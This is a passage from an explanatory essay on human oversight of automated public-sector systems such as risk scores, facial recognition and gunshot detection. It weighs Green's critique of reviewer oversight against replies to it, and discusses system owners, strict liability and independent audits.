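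An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone press a button. Judges who use their discretion to override risk scores often do so to detain people whom the scores would have released. Explanations meant to make oversight meaningful can lead people to trust wrong advice more. Green also sees a contradiction in asking people to correct a system that an agency bought because it outperforms them.

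He proposes that an agency should first justify using the system at all, with evidence that its staff can carry out the planned oversight. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Agents who review alerts from the border towers can't correct the towers' misses. Green's test would have exposed this basic weakness, because Customs and Border Protection would have had to measure recall separately or admit that nobody was checking it.

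### Replies to Green

People with their own evidence and the authority to override a system do sometimes stop its errors. Green himself cites a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A fault had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could read the allegations and look up each family's records, so they did not depend on the score.

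On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alert. By his own account, his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook.

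Petrov is famous because he was right, so his case does not show how often officers in his position would be right. He needed a second source of evidence, knowledge of the system's weaknesses and a superior who would listen. The safety office in Baltimore County also had what it needed to cancel the false gun alert, although other people later acted on the alert.

Some of Green's evidence is also out of date. He cites a study of early trials in London, in which officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. More than 99% of the alerts there are now correct, so misplaced trust probably does much less harm in total.

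Green's proposal has drawbacks too. An agency that must prove its case before adopting a system may have to keep a worse method while it gathers evidence, and the existing method rarely has to pass the same test. Public approval also doesn't guarantee a good system. The Oakland police department reports to a public privacy commission every year, yet its cameras still sent over a million alerts that the department couldn't handle. But the public knows about those alerts because of the report.

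Green also thinks that some uses, such as police facial recognition, are unjust no matter how accurate they are, and that better oversight would only make them harder to oppose. Someone who believes the police should be allowed to scan crowds for wanted people will not accept this, and no test of how well reviewers perform could settle the disagreement.

### Owners, shared duties, strict liability and audits

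Having a single system owner keeps everyone from assuming that someone else is in charge. The senior responsible officer for London's facial recognition has roughly this role, and M-25-21's signed acceptance of risk creates a similar one. But under the memorandum, officials should accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", and a junior official without a budget could become a moral crumple zone too. The owner needs the power to stop the system, pay for reviewers, refuse an update and demand logs from the provider.

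The provider and the deployer have to share some responsibility because they know different things. This works if each job has a named person on each side who knows what to send the other and by when. It is not enough for both organisations to care about accuracy. Establishing who was supposed to do what through a lawsuit is slow, as in the Kenwood case, where students are suing the company, the county, the school board and individual officials.

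Strict liability makes an organisation pay for certain harms even if it wasn't careless. It mainly helps the victim. A driver whom police stop at gunpoint can't easily find out whether the camera, the list or the officer was wrong, and shouldn't have to. The deployer could pay the driver, then recover some of the money from the provider or from the agency that made the list. United States law is very different, because officers often have immunity, and a city is generally liable under federal civil rights law only if its own policy or custom caused the harm.

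The European Union imposes strict liability for defective products, and a new directive explicitly extends it to software sold after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not a loss of liberty alone. The claimant must show that the product was defective, although courts can presume this when the technology makes proof too difficult. A face-matching system may not count as defective if its error rate is what its provider promised.

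Making an operator pay for only one kind of error can also make the other kind more common. Suppose a police force makes 40 wrongful stops a year and must pay $20,000 for each. Hiring a second reviewer for $300,000 a year would be worthwhile if it prevented 30 of those stops, because the force would save $600,000. But raising the alert threshold might prevent the same 30 stops at no cost to the force. The system would then miss more wanted people, and their later victims could seldom prove that it should have issued an alert.

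An independent audit can look at both kinds of error. Much of what the public knows about plate readers in Los Angeles and gunshot detectors in Chicago and New York comes from auditors with access to police records. The independent reviewer under M-25-21, by contrast, works for the same agency as the official who signs, and may find it hard to object to a project their managers want.

Auditors are slow, though, and they usually can't stop a system. Chicago's inspector general published its findings on ShotSpotter in 2021, and the city kept using the system until September 2024. A city could make audits more effective by requiring the system owner to reply publicly within a fixed time, say 60 days, by stopping the system, fixing the fault or explaining in writing why it should keep running.
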